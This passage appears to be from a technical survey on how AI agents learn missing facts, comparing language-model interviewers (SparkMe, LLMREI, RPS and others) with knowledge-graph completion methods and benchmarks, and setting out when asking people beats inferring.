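De Lima and Yang argue that interviews need a different kind of score, because different lines of questioning can uncover different facts. The recruiter's questions about relocating and coffee can each yield one bit of information but differ in usefulness, and the value of information can rank them only if there is a decision to make. A checklist of topics, such as past employers and knowledge of Python, would miss topics that come up unexpectedly. If a candidate mentions having worked at NASA, the recruiter will want to ask about the mission and the candidate's role in it.

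A defender of information gain can reply that the recruiter has chosen the wrong target. Suppose the target is whether the candidate will take the job. Half the candidates are willing to relocate, and 90% of those would take the job, compared with 10% of the rest. The recruiter then gains 0.53 bits about the target by asking about relocating, and nothing by asking about coffee. The two questions looked equal only because the comparison measured how uncertain the answers were, not what they revealed about anything the recruiter wanted to know.

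This reply works for the recruiter, but someone still has to choose the target by judging what is worth knowing. An oral historian could set the target as "whatever is worth recording about this person's life", but couldn't list the possible values of that target. Even the recruiter can't calculate the gain from "What else have you done?" without some idea of how often that question leads to an answer like NASA. Records of past interviews could supply a rough estimate.

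### What language models consider worth asking

An agent could instead let a language model judge directly what is worth pursuing. De Lima and Yang tested how far such judgements depend on which model makes them. They took 142 short arguments people had written about 71 controversial topics, two per topic. They asked 11 open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, whether each argument provided information worth pursuing for each of 71 objectives, one per topic. The models could answer "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain". The score was the probability a model gave to "Yes", which produced 10,082 scores per model.

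For most pairs of models, the correlation between their scores was 0.20 to 0.60, where 1 would be perfect agreement. One model, Phi-4-mini, had correlations of only 0.09 to 0.22 with the others. The models agreed most when an argument matched the objective. All of them gave at least 0.84 to an argument about multi-party systems when the objective was on the same topic. When the objective concerned opposing collectivism, two Llama models and Gemma gave the same argument 0.97 or more, while all three Qwen models gave it about zero. There are no correct scores to compare these with, so the results don't show which model has the best judgement.

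The researchers then simulated interviews of 100 steps. At each step, the agent chose among seven arguments, four on the current topic and three on others, and picked the one its model scored highest. Picking an argument stood for asking whether the respondent held that view, and a virtual coin flip decided whether the respondent confirmed it. The model's input included which arguments on the same topic the agent had already tried and whether the respondent had confirmed them.

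| How the agent chose | Steps that changed topic | Topics covered | Average steps in a row on one topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 30% | 23 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 35% | 27 | 2.8 |
| At random | 42% | 33 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 50% | 40 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 56% | 45 | 1.8 |

Nobody had told the models to prefer breadth or depth, yet one agent covered almost twice as many topics as another. The Qwen agent covered 48 topics when it could choose from 13 arguments, up from 35 when it could choose from three. Part of that increase comes from the test's design, because 46% of the arguments in the longer list came from other topics, compared with a third in the shorter one.

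The wording of the reply options had an even larger effect on one model. When De Lima and Yang replaced "Yes" and "No" with "Valuable" and "Not valuable", Ministral 8B went from covering 34 topics to 54. That increase is nearly as large as the gap between the narrowest and broadest models in the main test. Most of the other models they tested changed much less. Developers who want a broad or a deep interview should set the balance between breadth and depth explicitly, since a model's default may depend on wording.

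Most of the larger models moved on once they had an answer, under a prompt that said repeated information was less valuable. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score for arguments very similar to one the respondent had already confirmed fell from 0.82 without the interview transcript to 0.26 with it, and the agent chose such arguments 4% of the time instead of 21%. Phi-4-mini chose them more often with the transcript, 47% of the time instead of 34%. When the researchers removed the sentence about repetition from the prompt, the reduction in scores largely disappeared, even in the larger models, so giving a model the transcript is not enough to stop it from repeating itself.

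The agents in the experiment chose from arguments that people had already written, so respondents could not bring up new topics, such as NASA or a radiator valve, as they could in an open-ended interview.

### Rewarding what the guide left out

Many interviewers work from a guide, which fixes the topics but not the questions. Adeseye and colleagues built an interviewer to adapt to people's expertise. It had five research areas and 16 questions, 15 of which it wrote during the conversation. A guide lets the agent measure its progress, but an agent that tries only to complete the guide has no reason to follow up on a surprising answer.

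Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026), in *SparkMe*, proposed a score that rewards both:

U = αC + γE − βL

C measures how thoroughly the interview covered the subtopics in the guide. E does the same for relevant subtopics that the respondent raised but the guide had left out. L is the burden on the respondent, measured here as the number of questions after the first ten. The Greek letters are weights that the researcher chooses. In the tests, the guide had 48 subtopics about AI at work, and the weights were α = 1/48, γ = 1/24 and β = 1/72. Fully covering a subtopic from the guide therefore offset the burden of one and a half extra questions, and fully covering an unforeseen one offset the burden of three.

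The agent can't calculate E in advance, so it estimates it by imagining how the conversation might continue. Every two turns, a language model writes three possible continuations, each with three questions and the respondent's replies. The agent scores them and steers the conversation towards the best one. In one test, a simulated lawyer said that an AI system's mistakes had exposed a blind spot in their research. The agent imagined asking whether the lawyer ever provoked such mistakes on purpose. It then asked how the lawyer used AI to test their own reasoning, a question that was not in the guide. The real replies differed from the imagined ones, but those only had to show that the subject was promising.

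With 200 simulated workers, SparkMe covered 98% of the guide within 38 turns, compared with 93% for the best of four other interviewers. None of the other four covered any unforeseen subtopics. This is surprising because one of them was designed to follow tangents, and it may reflect the strict definition of a new subtopic more than the interviewers' abilities. A study of 70 people from seven professions, each interviewed by either SparkMe or its strongest competitor, provides better evidence. Participants and others in their professions rated SparkMe's interviews as better and more adaptive.

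Language models did much of the scoring in the simulated tests. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) partly supports this practice. On 100 interview excerpts, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with three experienced researchers about as well as they agreed with one another on whether questions were leading (0.70 versus 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement) or unclear (0.60 versus 0.62). The study did not check the model's ratings of how comfortable respondents felt.

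### Interviews about what software should do

Software developers interview future users to find out what a program should do. In *LLMREI*, Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025) had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, conduct 33 such interviews by text. Students played either the owner of a hair and nail salon who needed a booking system or the manager of a ski resort with three locations. The two role descriptions contained 20 requirements, and the researchers counted how many appeared in each interview's summary.

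They compared two sets of instructions. The short version, three sentences long, told the model to find out everything the user envisioned and to ask only one question at a time, or two on the same topic. The long version added a five-step guide based on advice for human interviewers. With the short version, the agent found 61% of the requirements in full and another 13% in part. The long version found somewhat fewer, though the difference was not significant. The interviews also differed in the kinds of questions the agent asked:

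| Kind of question | Short instructions | Long instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, would suit any project | 27% | 28% |
| Standard, with a detail such as the project's name filled in | 13% | 29% |
| Follows up something the user said | 44% | 32% |
| Introduces a new idea | 15% | 10% |

Questions that introduce new ideas can remind users of things they had forgotten, but they can also influence what users say they want. For example, the agent asked one salon owner about loyalty programmes. When another user wasn't sure how customers would book and asked for help, the agent described the whole process. If a user agrees to such a suggestion, the developers may record the agent's idea as the user's wish. An agent should therefore note whether it or the user first raised each requirement.

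Korn and colleagues compared the agent's interviews with 18 from an earlier study, in which trained students had played the interviewer. Reviewers in both studies filled in similar questionnaires about common mistakes, such as asking vague questions or leaving out a final summary. The agent made about as many mistakes as the students. It was better at prioritizing features, and with the long instructions it more reliably ended with a summary. The comparison did not cover how many requirements the students found, so it doesn't show that the agent learned as much as they did.

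The agent with short instructions missed many requirements in each interview, but across all its interviews it found every requirement at least once. This supports the researchers' suggestion of using such agents to interview many people early in a project, before human interviewers follow up on the difficult points.

### Facts that people hold back

A client may tell a lawyer where a fight took place but leave out who threw the first punch. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *RPS*, trained an agent to question people who know something but would rather not say it. The agent doesn't learn to write questions. It learns which style of questioning to use next, and a language model writes the question in that style. The styles come from guides for lawyers:

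- open questions that let the client tell the story;
- narrow questions that confirm a time, place or object;
- questions that check one detail against another;
- confrontational questions about gaps in the story.

After each reply, the agent receives the reward

r = (d before − d after) / d before

where d is the distance between the facts it has and the full facts of the case. Reducing the distance from 10 to 8 earns 0.2, and so does reducing it from 5 to 4. Without the division, the agent would earn less and less as it approached the truth, so it would have little reason to pursue the last few facts.

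The researchers took 1,000 records of Chinese criminal cases and had a language model list the facts in each and mark them as good, bad or neutral for the defendant. They made a second set of 1,000 cases by having a model add plausible details. They used half of each set for training. A simulated client answered questions about good and neutral facts honestly, but admitted a bad fact only if asked about it directly.

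After ten rounds, the trained agent scored higher than any single style on both sets of cases. It also beat an agent whose language model invented a new strategy each turn. On the cases with more detail, open questions started slowly but finished second, which suggests that narrow questions asked too early can close off useful subjects.

These scores measure how accurate the agent's recorded facts are, not how many hidden facts it uncovered. The published measure takes each recorded fact, finds the most similar true fact and averages the similarities, so an agent that recorded only one true fact would get a perfect score. The reward formula requires a distance rather than a similarity, so the researchers presumably reversed the measure somewhere.

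The simulated clients also may have made pressure look more effective than it is. The instructions for confrontational questions assume that clients tell the truth when asked directly. The simulated client did, but a real client might lie or leave. One sample question confronts the client with surveillance footage, and an agent that copied it without having footage would be lying to the person it is supposed to help.

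### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

Some people are willing to share what they know but can't explain it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit and wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". An experienced maths tutor may know how to respond to a wrong answer without being able to state a rule. An agent may be able to find the rule by observing the tutor, if the tutor's behaviour reflects it.

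Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, compared the two approaches. An earlier team had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their explanations into three steps: identify the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Cho and colleagues asked GPT-4o to work out how the experts think from 320 short conversations in which a child made a maths mistake. Each conversation came with one reply by a novice tutor and one by an expert. GPT-4o produced eight steps, including acknowledging the student's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt.

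The researchers then asked 456 people who had never tutored maths to reply to five mistakes each, after reading one set of steps or none. GPT-4o rated each reply from 0 to 10 for how useful and how caring it was, and the researchers compared the average with the rating of an expert's reply to the same mistake.

| Guidance the novices received | Points behind the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
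| The experts' own three steps | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps, without seeing any conversations | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's steps from conversations, limited to three | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's steps from conversations, no limit | −0.09 |

The steps from conversations closed the gap only when GPT-4o could use as many as it liked. With a limit of three, they helped no more than the experts' own account. Some of the difficulty the experts seemed to have in explaining themselves may therefore come from the format of their account, which gave long lists of strategies and intentions to choose from instead of instructions. But format can't explain everything, because the nine steps GPT-4o wrote without any conversations also did no better than the experts' account.

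Most of the advantage over the experts' account was in how caring the replies were, and the difference in usefulness was not significant. About 60% of the novices who had the eight steps opened with something like "Good try", compared with about 40% of those who had the steps written without conversations. If asked, experts could surely have told an interviewer that novices should praise the child's effort.

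A further concern is that the ratings probably reward something besides expertise, such as explicit encouragement. In a separate test, GPT-4o wrote the replies itself. Without guidance, its replies scored about as well as the experts' own, and with the eight-step guidance they scored 0.68 points higher than the experts'. Rules that only captured what experts do should bring a model up to their level, not above it. Eight experienced tutors did broadly agree with GPT-4o's ratings, with a correlation of 0.71, and newer Claude models gave similar results. Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, did not benefit from the conversations.

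Asking people about themselves can also miss what determines their decisions. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), a language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each. It asked ten open questions about their lives and values, then three to five follow-ups based on their answers. The participants then said what they would do in 25 dilemmas, and GPT-5 tried to predict their choices. GPT-5 was right 40.0% of the time with the interview and 39.2% without it. Guessing the other participants' most common answer worked slightly better, at 40.7%. Among the 26 people who also answered four fixed follow-up questions, the tailored follow-ups did no better than the fixed ones.

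A second model examined wrong predictions and, for 85% of them, found nothing in the interview that would have pointed to the right choice. Yet the tailored follow-ups raised GPT-5's success at guessing people's personality types from 33% to 54%, so the interviews did contain information. This supports the earlier reply about choosing a target, since learning about someone's character may not help much in predicting their decisions. The fixed questions about a forced compromise and about breaking a rule were closer to the dilemmas but didn't help either, so aiming roughly at the target is not enough. Su and colleagues suggest asking what people did in past situations that closely resemble the decision being predicted.

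An agent can often combine asking with observing. Several years of sensor readings could show that the caretaker leaves one valve open every January, but not that the pipes once froze, or whether the valve could be closed now that the school has new insulation. The agent could look for the pattern first and then ask, "Why do you leave that valve open, and when would you close it?" The caretaker can then explain a specific habit instead of guessing which habits might interest the agent.

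### Learning from staff corrections at Meta

In September 2026, Meta described an agent that learns from the company's compliance specialists in a similar way, by showing them its work. The agent assesses whether products comply with the relevant rules. It keeps its knowledge of how Meta interprets those rules in more than 200 text files, and its methods in separate files called recipes. It stops at set points so that a specialist can check its reasoning. If a case is unclear or the evidence supports more than one reading, it asks the specialist to decide.

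When a specialist corrects the agent, the system does the following:

1. It checks whether the agent could have reached the right conclusion from its files. If so, the fault lies in a recipe. If not, a fact is missing. If the specialists disagree among themselves, the system refers the question to them for discussion.
2. It drafts the smallest change that would fix the problem. A separate agent, which doesn't know the reason for the change, looks for contradictions and other errors.
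3. It runs the original case again, then a set of older test cases, to make sure that the change works and breaks nothing else.
4. A specialist approves or rejects the change. The case then joins the tests that future changes must pass.

An earlier version sorted corrections by how specialists phrased them. It assumed that a fact was missing when a specialist added information, and that the method was faulty when a specialist redirected the agent. Meta abandoned this because a specialist who corrects a conclusion might be pointing to either problem. Any agent that learns from conversation should be similarly cautious, since the phrasing of a reply seldom shows what the agent got wrong.

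Meta itself reports that after six weeks of development its specialists found the agent's work useful "almost all the time", that assessments took minutes instead of days, and that no change had made the agent worse on its tests. It doesn't say how many specialists, cases or corrections there were, and it doesn't compare the agent with specialists working alone. The tests can detect only the kinds of error they cover. The one precise figure, a reduction of about 80% in the text the agent processes per turn, measures efficiency, not accuracy.

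Specialists find it easier to correct a draft than to describe everything they know, but an agent that learns from their corrections never learns what they think about issues that no product raises. *Diversity Meets Relevancy* (Constantinides, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system deployed by IBM that starts with questions instead. Several language-model agents generate questions about industrial equipment for data scientists who often have no specialist to consult. The system checks that the questions are varied and relevant, so it can raise an issue before it comes up in a case, but someone still has to find the answer.

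## Asking people compared with inferring the missing facts

An agent can sometimes fill a gap in its knowledge base without asking a person. Suppose it doesn't know which fuel heats Hill School, but it knows that the school is in the middle of a town and nearly all the other town schools burn gas. Gas is then a good guess. Passive completion makes guesses like this for millions of entries at once, using facts the agent already has or a trained model. This disturbs nobody, so an agent needs a reason to ask people instead.

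### Scoring a fact with vectors and a matrix

Most passive completion works on knowledge graphs, where each fact is a triple such as (Hill School, heats with, gas). RESCAL, a 2011 method that Kim, Xie and Ong extended in *Probabilistic Knowledge Graph Construction* (2016), turns each entity into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and each relation into a matrix, which is a square grid of numbers. It scores a triple by multiplying the first entity's vector h, the relation's matrix R and the second entity's vector t. With two numbers per entity, this comes to

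score = h₁R₁₁t₁ + h₁R₁₂t₂ + h₂R₂₁t₁ + h₂R₂₂t₂

Suppose Hill School is (0.9, 0.2), gas is (1, 0) and oil is (0, 1). The matrix for "heats with" has 0.9 and 0.1 in its top row, and 0.2 and 0.8 in its bottom row. The terms that are not zero give:

- gas: 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.85
- oil: 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.25

The program therefore predicts gas. Training sets these numbers, adjusting them until the recorded triples score close to 1 and other triples close to 0. There are too few numbers to memorise every triple separately, so entities with similar facts end up with similar vectors. Hill School's vector resembles those of other town schools, so gas scores high even though nobody has recorded it.

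Real systems use hundreds of numbers per entity. Later methods also changed the scoring. TransE, for example, gives each relation a vector instead of a matrix, adds it to the first entity's vector, and measures how close the sum is to the second entity's vector.

An older approach is to look for rules in the graph. *Neurosymbolic AI for Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (DeLong, Fernández Mir and Fleuriot, 2023) gives the example that two people who like each other are friends. A program can find such rules by counting how often they hold, whereas in attribute exploration the program asks an expert to confirm them. People can read the rules and see why the program made a prediction, but rule-based programs often work poorly on large graphs and in cases that no rule covers.

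### Completion with language models

The vectors in RESCAL come only from the pattern of links, so the program would make the same predictions if every name were a random code. A language model can also use what the names mean. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GS-Quant*, combine the two sources of information. For a question such as (Christmas, month, ?), their program does the following:

1. It takes a ranked shortlist of possible answers from an existing completion model.
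2. It describes each entity by a short code, made from its vector and its text. The early symbols stand for broad categories, such as "person", and later ones for finer distinctions, such as "artist".
3. It gives the question, related facts and the codes to a language model, which has learned the codes as new words. The model picks one entity from the shortlist.
4. It moves that entity to the top of the list and leaves the others in order.

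Researchers usually test completion by hiding known facts and checking how high the program ranks the missing entity. They report how often the right entity comes first or in the top ten. They also report the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is the average of 1 divided by the right entity's position. Positions of 1, 2 and 10 would give (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.53.

One common benchmark, FB15k-237, contains general facts about 14,541 entities. These results come from Xie and colleagues and from Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Knowledge Graph Completion Combining Discrete Structural Coding with Similar Entity Information*, which presents a method called CoSC:

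| Method | Right entity first | Right entity in the top ten | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| RotatE (2019), vectors only | 24.1% | 53.3% | 0.338 |
| GS-Quant (2026) | 38.6% | 59.2% | 0.455 |
| ReaLM (2026) | 40.2% | 60.3% | 0.467 |
| CoSC (2026) | 36.7% | 74.3% | 0.502 |

CoSC's figures are probably not comparable with the rest. The standard test has 40,932 questions, one about each end of 20,466 hidden facts. Wang and colleagues report 22,850, so they seem to have merged questions that share several right answers and given credit for any of them. Small differences between the other methods also mean little. SSQR, a 2025 method, ranks the right entity first 34.9% of the time in one of the two papers and 39.3% in the other, possibly because the underlying language models differed.

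Language models have improved the first guess, but on this benchmark it is still wrong about 60% of the time. GS-Quant does better on WN18RR, a graph of word meanings, where its first guess is right 59.4% of the time. CoSC uses a language model with 8 billion parameters, and GS-Quant uses models of similar size. Today's largest models might do better, especially on well-known facts that were in their training data.

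### Why the benchmark scores mislead

In these tests, every question has an answer because the researchers made the questions by hiding facts, but an agent with a real knowledge base doesn't know which of its gaps have answers. For example, a program that must rank possible spouses will rank someone first even for a person who never married. The entities and 237 relations in FB15k-237 could form about 50 billion triples, nearly all of them false or meaningless.

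The tests also count every absent fact as false, which can make a program look worse than it is. Suppose Hill School also has solar heating, but the graph records only gas. A program that ranks solar above gas then loses points for a correct prediction. *On Large-scale Evaluation of Embedding Models for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2025) describes this problem. Researchers leave out competing answers they know are true, but nobody knows how many other true facts are missing, as *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026) points out. Two annotators checked a sample of 120 triples for *From Extraction to Governed Memory* (2026), a paper on building graphs from documents, and found that the documents supported many triples the benchmark would have marked as wrong.

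*TRIAGE* (2026) describes two further problems. Ranks depend on the number of candidates, so scores from different graphs are hard to compare. Some graphs also store the same fact in both directions, so a program that has seen that Ann is Ben's mother can easily "predict" that Ben is Ann's child.

A program can rank the right answer highly without its score being a sensible probability. *Evaluating the Calibration of Knowledge Graph Embeddings for Trustworthy Link Prediction* (Safavi, Koutra and Meij, 2020) gives the example of a program that scores possible answers for Beyoncé's citizenship, with India at 0.91, the USA at 0.04 and jazz music at 0.02. The right answer comes second, which is a good result on a ranking test, but an agent that trusted the scores would record the wrong country.

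To find out how often new predictions are right, the researchers had four models predict how pairs of entities were related, before and after calibration. Calibration adjusts a model's scores so that, for example, predictions with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Each time, the researchers kept predictions that were absent from the graph and had at least 80% confidence. Paid workers checked 1,152 predictions in all against Wikidata or Wikipedia, and found that 30% were right before calibration and 55% after. Calibration had reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to about 2 or 3 percentage points on hidden facts, but the gap was still 30 points on the new predictions.

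The new predictions were harder than average because the researchers had removed every case in which the model's top-ranked answer was already in the graph. But new predictions are the ones that matter for completion, since only they would add anything to the graph. The four models were already old in 2020, so current models may well be more accurate, but a high score on hidden facts is not enough to show that they are.

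### How likely an absent fact is to be true

Shihab, Tamanna and colleagues (2026), in *BLADE*, separate whether a fact is true from whether anyone has recorded it. Let p be the chance that a fact is true, before the agent checks whether it is in the graph, and let r be the chance that the graph contains it if it is true. If false facts never get into the graph, Bayes' rule gives

P(true | absent) = p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

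Suppose the graph records gas heating for 30% of schools. If only those schools have it, a school without a record does not have gas. But if 60% of schools have it and the graph records half of them, a school without a record has a 0.6 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.3) = 43% chance of having gas.

The agent can't tell from the graph alone which is right, because p × r is 0.3 in both cases. Shihab and colleagues make the same point and estimate r from the type of relation and the number of links each entity has. Asking people is more direct. If the agent randomly picked 50 schools without a record and asked each one, it would expect to find no schools with gas in one case and about 21 in the other. The answers would help it interpret thousands of other gaps, so they may be far more useful than the 50 entries they fill.

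### What it would cost to ask about everything

The full table that Chen and colleagues built for their guessing game has 18.2 million gaps. At three questions per game, getting one answer for each gap would take about 6 million games, even if the agent guessed every person correctly and players answered every question. A single answer would still leave the agent unsure, and getting ten answers for each gap would take about 61 million games.

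The number would be even higher because players mostly choose famous people. A person's row has about 1,750 gaps on average, so collecting one answer for each gap takes about 580 games about that person. If players choose someone once in 100,000 games, filling that person's row would take about 58 million games.

Paid workers would get to obscure people sooner. In another experiment by Safavi and colleagues, workers took about 32 seconds to complete a fact and cite a source with a model's help. At that speed, 18.2 million entries would take about 162,000 hours, or 80 years of full-time work for one person.

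Inferring missing facts takes much less time than asking people for them. In *Progressive Knowledge Graph Completion*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2024) wrote a program that finds the highest-scoring triples in a graph with at least 30 billion possible ones. It took 50 seconds, compared with an estimated 243 days without their shortcuts. One shortcut was to skip combinations that make no sense, such as those with a person where a city should be.

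| | Asking people | Passive completion |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Good if the respondent knows or can look it up | Good for regular patterns, poor for exceptions |
| Cost of one more fact | Somebody's time | Almost nothing after training |
| Coverage | The few entries the agent asks about | Any combination of known entities and relations |
| New facts | Can include entities and subjects the agent has never met | Only new links between things already in the graph |
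| Typical errors | Ignorance, slips, outdated memories and lies | Treating an unusual case as a typical one |

Inference can also spread an error further than asking a person does. A caretaker who misremembers the school's fuel makes one entry wrong, and a colleague may correct it. If the graph has records only for town schools, passive completion may wrongly predict gas for every village school, and the graph will contain no records that reveal the error. If the agent stores those predictions as facts and trains on them, it will become more confident in the same mistake.

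Passive completion is also weakest where a new fact would be most informative. If Hill School is the only school in town that kept its oil tank, its vector will still resemble its neighbours' vectors. A school that opened last week has no vector. *A Mechanistic Study on the Impact of Entity Degree Distribution* (2025) treats predicting facts about such new entities as a separate problem. To make these predictions, a program needs other information about the entities, such as a written description.

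The fact that the radiator valve has to stay open in January can't be inferred either, but for a different reason. The graph has no entity for the valve and no relation for what the caretaker does to it, so there is no gap to fill. A language model that picks from a shortlist has the same limit, and so does an agent that asks people only the questions in a fixed table.

### The direct evidence

Chen and colleagues write that their method completes a knowledge base in a "highly accurate" way because it is interactive, whereas most methods rely on inference. Their experiments do not test this, because they compared their way of choosing gaps with two simplified versions of itself, and all three asked players. The simulated players also took their answers from the table used as the ground truth, so asking them was bound to bring the agent's table closer to it.

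The researchers could easily have added a passive method. They had already hidden a fifth of the filled entries and used matrix factorisation to predict which cells had replies. They could have trained the same method to predict what the replies said, then compared its accuracy on the hidden entries with the accuracy of the answers the agent collected.

Kim and colleagues came closer to a comparison by using inference to choose the questions. Their agent proposes triples to an expert, who says whether each is true. It wants to find as many true triples as possible, so it has to balance asking about triples that are probably true against exploring parts of the graph it knows little about. It does this by Thompson sampling, a method for choosing between options with uncertain rewards:

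1. It keeps several complete versions of the vectors and matrices, all of them plausible given the answers so far.
2. It picks one version at random, favouring those that predicted recent answers well.
3. It asks about the triple that scores highest in that version, leaving out triples it has already asked about.
4. It uses the answer to update every version, then starts again.

Suppose only two triples remain. One scores 0.7 in every version. The other scores 0.9 in four of ten equally likely versions and 0.1 in the other six, averaging 0.42. An agent that used the average would ask about the first triple. An agent using Thompson sampling would ask about the second 40% of the time, because the second scores higher in four of the ten versions. This agent explores less when the versions agree more.

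The researchers used three small datasets, with stored answers in place of an expert:

| Dataset | Subject | Entities | Relations | True triples | Share of possible triples that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinship | Family relationships | 104 | 26 | 10,790 | 3.8% |
| UMLS | Medical concepts | 135 | 49 | 6,752 | 0.8% |
| Nation | Relations between countries | 14 | 56 | 2,024 | 18.4% |

The agent began with no facts, and the researchers measured two things as it asked questions. Cumulative gain is the number of true triples the agent has found so far. ROC-AUC measures how well it can predict triples it has not asked about. It is the chance that a random true triple gets a higher score than a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. The researchers set aside 30% of the triples for this test.

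Thompson sampling with the basic model found the most true triples on all three datasets and predicted the remaining ones about as well as the alternatives. The researchers also built models that learn from chains of two links. For example, if Joe Biden was Barack Obama's running mate and Obama was president of the United States, then Biden was probably vice president. When all the models trained on the same small sample of facts, the best chain model usually predicted missing triples more accurately than the basic model. But when the models had to choose questions, both kinds of chain model found fewer true triples than the basic one on every dataset.

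Kim and colleagues suggest that prediction depends on finding the right patterns, while choosing questions depends on knowing how uncertain those patterns still are. A developer therefore can't use completion benchmark scores to pick a model for an agent that asks questions.

Kim and colleagues also tested two strategies that Hiroshi Kajino and colleagues proposed in 2015. In one, the agent asks about the triple with the least certain prediction, to improve the model's predictions. In the other, it asks about the triple most likely to be true, to collect facts. In Kajino's tests, each strategy served its own purpose better than the other did. In Kim's tests, the fact-collecting strategy found no more true triples than the other, and on UMLS it found fewer. Kim and colleagues think this is because their agent started with no facts and asked one question at a time, while Kajino's started with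 some facts and asked up to 1,000 questions at once.

The study's "passive learning" baseline also asks the expert questions, but picks them at random. On UMLS, a random question has only about a 1 in 130 chance of turning up a true triple, so this baseline is easy to beat. The result shows that an agent should choose its questions with care, but not whether asking is better than inferring. No newer experiment seems to give an asking agent and a passive one the same knowledge gaps and compare what they record.

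### Predictions for people to check

The closest thing to such a comparison is an experiment in which people worked with a model's predictions. Safavi and colleagues took 678 facts about writers from Wikidata and removed the relation from each. Workers saw a sentence such as "Ursula K. Le Guin ____ Locus Award for Best Science Fiction Novel", chose from five relations the model had suggested, such as "won the" and "was born in", and had to cite a source. One group also saw the model's calibrated confidence in each option.

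| Who chose the relation | Correct | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 62.7% | – |
| 226 people without confidence figures | 89.8% | 36.9 seconds |
| 202 people with confidence figures | 91.8% | 31.9 seconds |

People were far more accurate than the model, but they could look up the answers on the site the researchers had taken them from, so the result shows the advantage of having a source rather than of knowing more. The confidence figures made people slightly more accurate and 13% faster. They evidently did not just pick the model's top answer, since they would then have been right much less often.

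The five options always included the right answer. In ordinary use they sometimes won't, and people may then accept a plausible wrong answer. Huang found that real users often don't correct a chatbot's errors, so an agent should offer "none of these" and ask for a source when it asks people to check its predictions.

Li and colleagues extended this division of labour to a whole graph. Their program trains a model on the known facts, picks the most promising absent triples, sends them to a verifier and adds those that pass. It then repeats the process with the next batch. In one test, it started with 90% of a graph called FB15k and ran for 200 rounds. The completion figures they report imply that it recovered these shares of the missing facts:

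| Model | MRR on the usual ranking test | Missing facts recovered |
|---|---|---|
| UniBi-O(3) | 0.548 | 95% |
| RESCAL | 0.450 | 88% |
| ComplEx | 0.547 | 86% |
| TransE | 0.487 | 13% |

RESCAL had the lowest MRR of the nine models tested but recovered more facts than all except two versions of UniBi. MRR compares possible answers to the same question, but choosing which triples to send to a verifier means comparing triples from different questions, and scores may not be on the same scale for each relation. If scores for "born in" can reach 2 and scores for "married to" can reach only 1, a score of 1 is middling for "born in" but the highest possible for "married to". UniBi keeps every score between −1 and 1, which probably explains much of its success. On the other graph, WN18, MRR and the number of facts recovered agreed better.

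Retraining on the confirmed facts helped most models very little. The program had sent the verifier triples it already rated as likely, so a "yes" gave it almost no new information. Kajino's two strategies involve the same choice between using people's time to confirm an agent's best guesses, which fills the graph quickly, and using it to resolve uncertain cases, which improves later guesses.

The verifier in this experiment was a program that looked up each triple among the hidden facts. It never made lookup mistakes, but it rejected true facts that the original graph lacked. Both graphs state many facts in both directions, and the researchers kept these duplicates for realism. Recovery rates would probably be lower in a graph without them.

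The newer BLADE method ranks absent triples for people to check by combining its own predictions with the chance that a true fact would be missing. It also uses a small model that imitates a language model's judgements of plausibility. Shihab and colleagues tested BLADE on five graphs by hiding true facts and mixing them with similar false ones. Of the 500 triples that BLADE ranked highest, 82% to 88% were true, compared with 67% to 73% when it used only its predicted probabilities. True facts were much more common in these mixtures than among all absent triples, so a curator of a real graph should expect a smaller share to be true.

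Other recent systems change who checks the triples or which triples they check. In *Kastor* (2025), people label only the triples on which the stored graph disagrees with a program that extracts facts from text, and the program then retrains on those labels. *OMNIA* (2026) replaces the person with a language model, which judges triples that a TransE model has already filtered. This saves human labor, but it is still passive completion. A language model that has never read about Hill School can judge whether gas is plausible, but it can't tell whether the school actually uses gas.

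### When to ask and when to infer

Suppose the agent loses 10 points for a wrong entry and 1 point for asking a person. People answer correctly 95% of the time, so an agent that asks loses 1.5 points on average, 1 for asking and 0.5 from wrong answers. If it instead records a prediction that has a chance p of being right, it loses 10 × (1 − p) points on average. The agent should therefore record the prediction if p is above 85%, and otherwise ask.

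This rule works only if the agent's confidence is justified. At 90% confidence, the agent expects to lose 1 point by recording its prediction, so it doesn't ask. If such predictions are right only 55% of the time, it loses 4.5 points on average and should have asked. Over 10,000 entries, it would lose 45,000 points by recording its predictions and 15,000 by asking about them all. Checking 100 randomly chosen predictions with people would lose it 100 points and show that it was overconfident.

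Sometimes an agent can neither ask a person nor infer the missing fact. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes a program that accepts a predicted fact only if it conflicts with nothing in the graph and its evidence scores high enough. Otherwise it leaves the gap empty. The score takes into account how many independent sources support the fact and whether a language model judges that their text implies it. An agent with access to people could use the rejected predictions as a list of questions to ask.

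Inference is better when very many facts are missing, similar entries are mostly complete, and a few errors would do little harm. For example, a guessing game with entries for 10,000 people should infer that each has a mother rather than ask its players. Asking is better when an error would do serious harm, when the entity is new or unusual, or when the fact has changed since the records were made. It is also better when the answer exists only in someone's memory or paper files. An agent might infer from the dates at other schools that Hill School got its boiler between 2005 and 2020, but the business manager can find the invoice, which would narrow the date.
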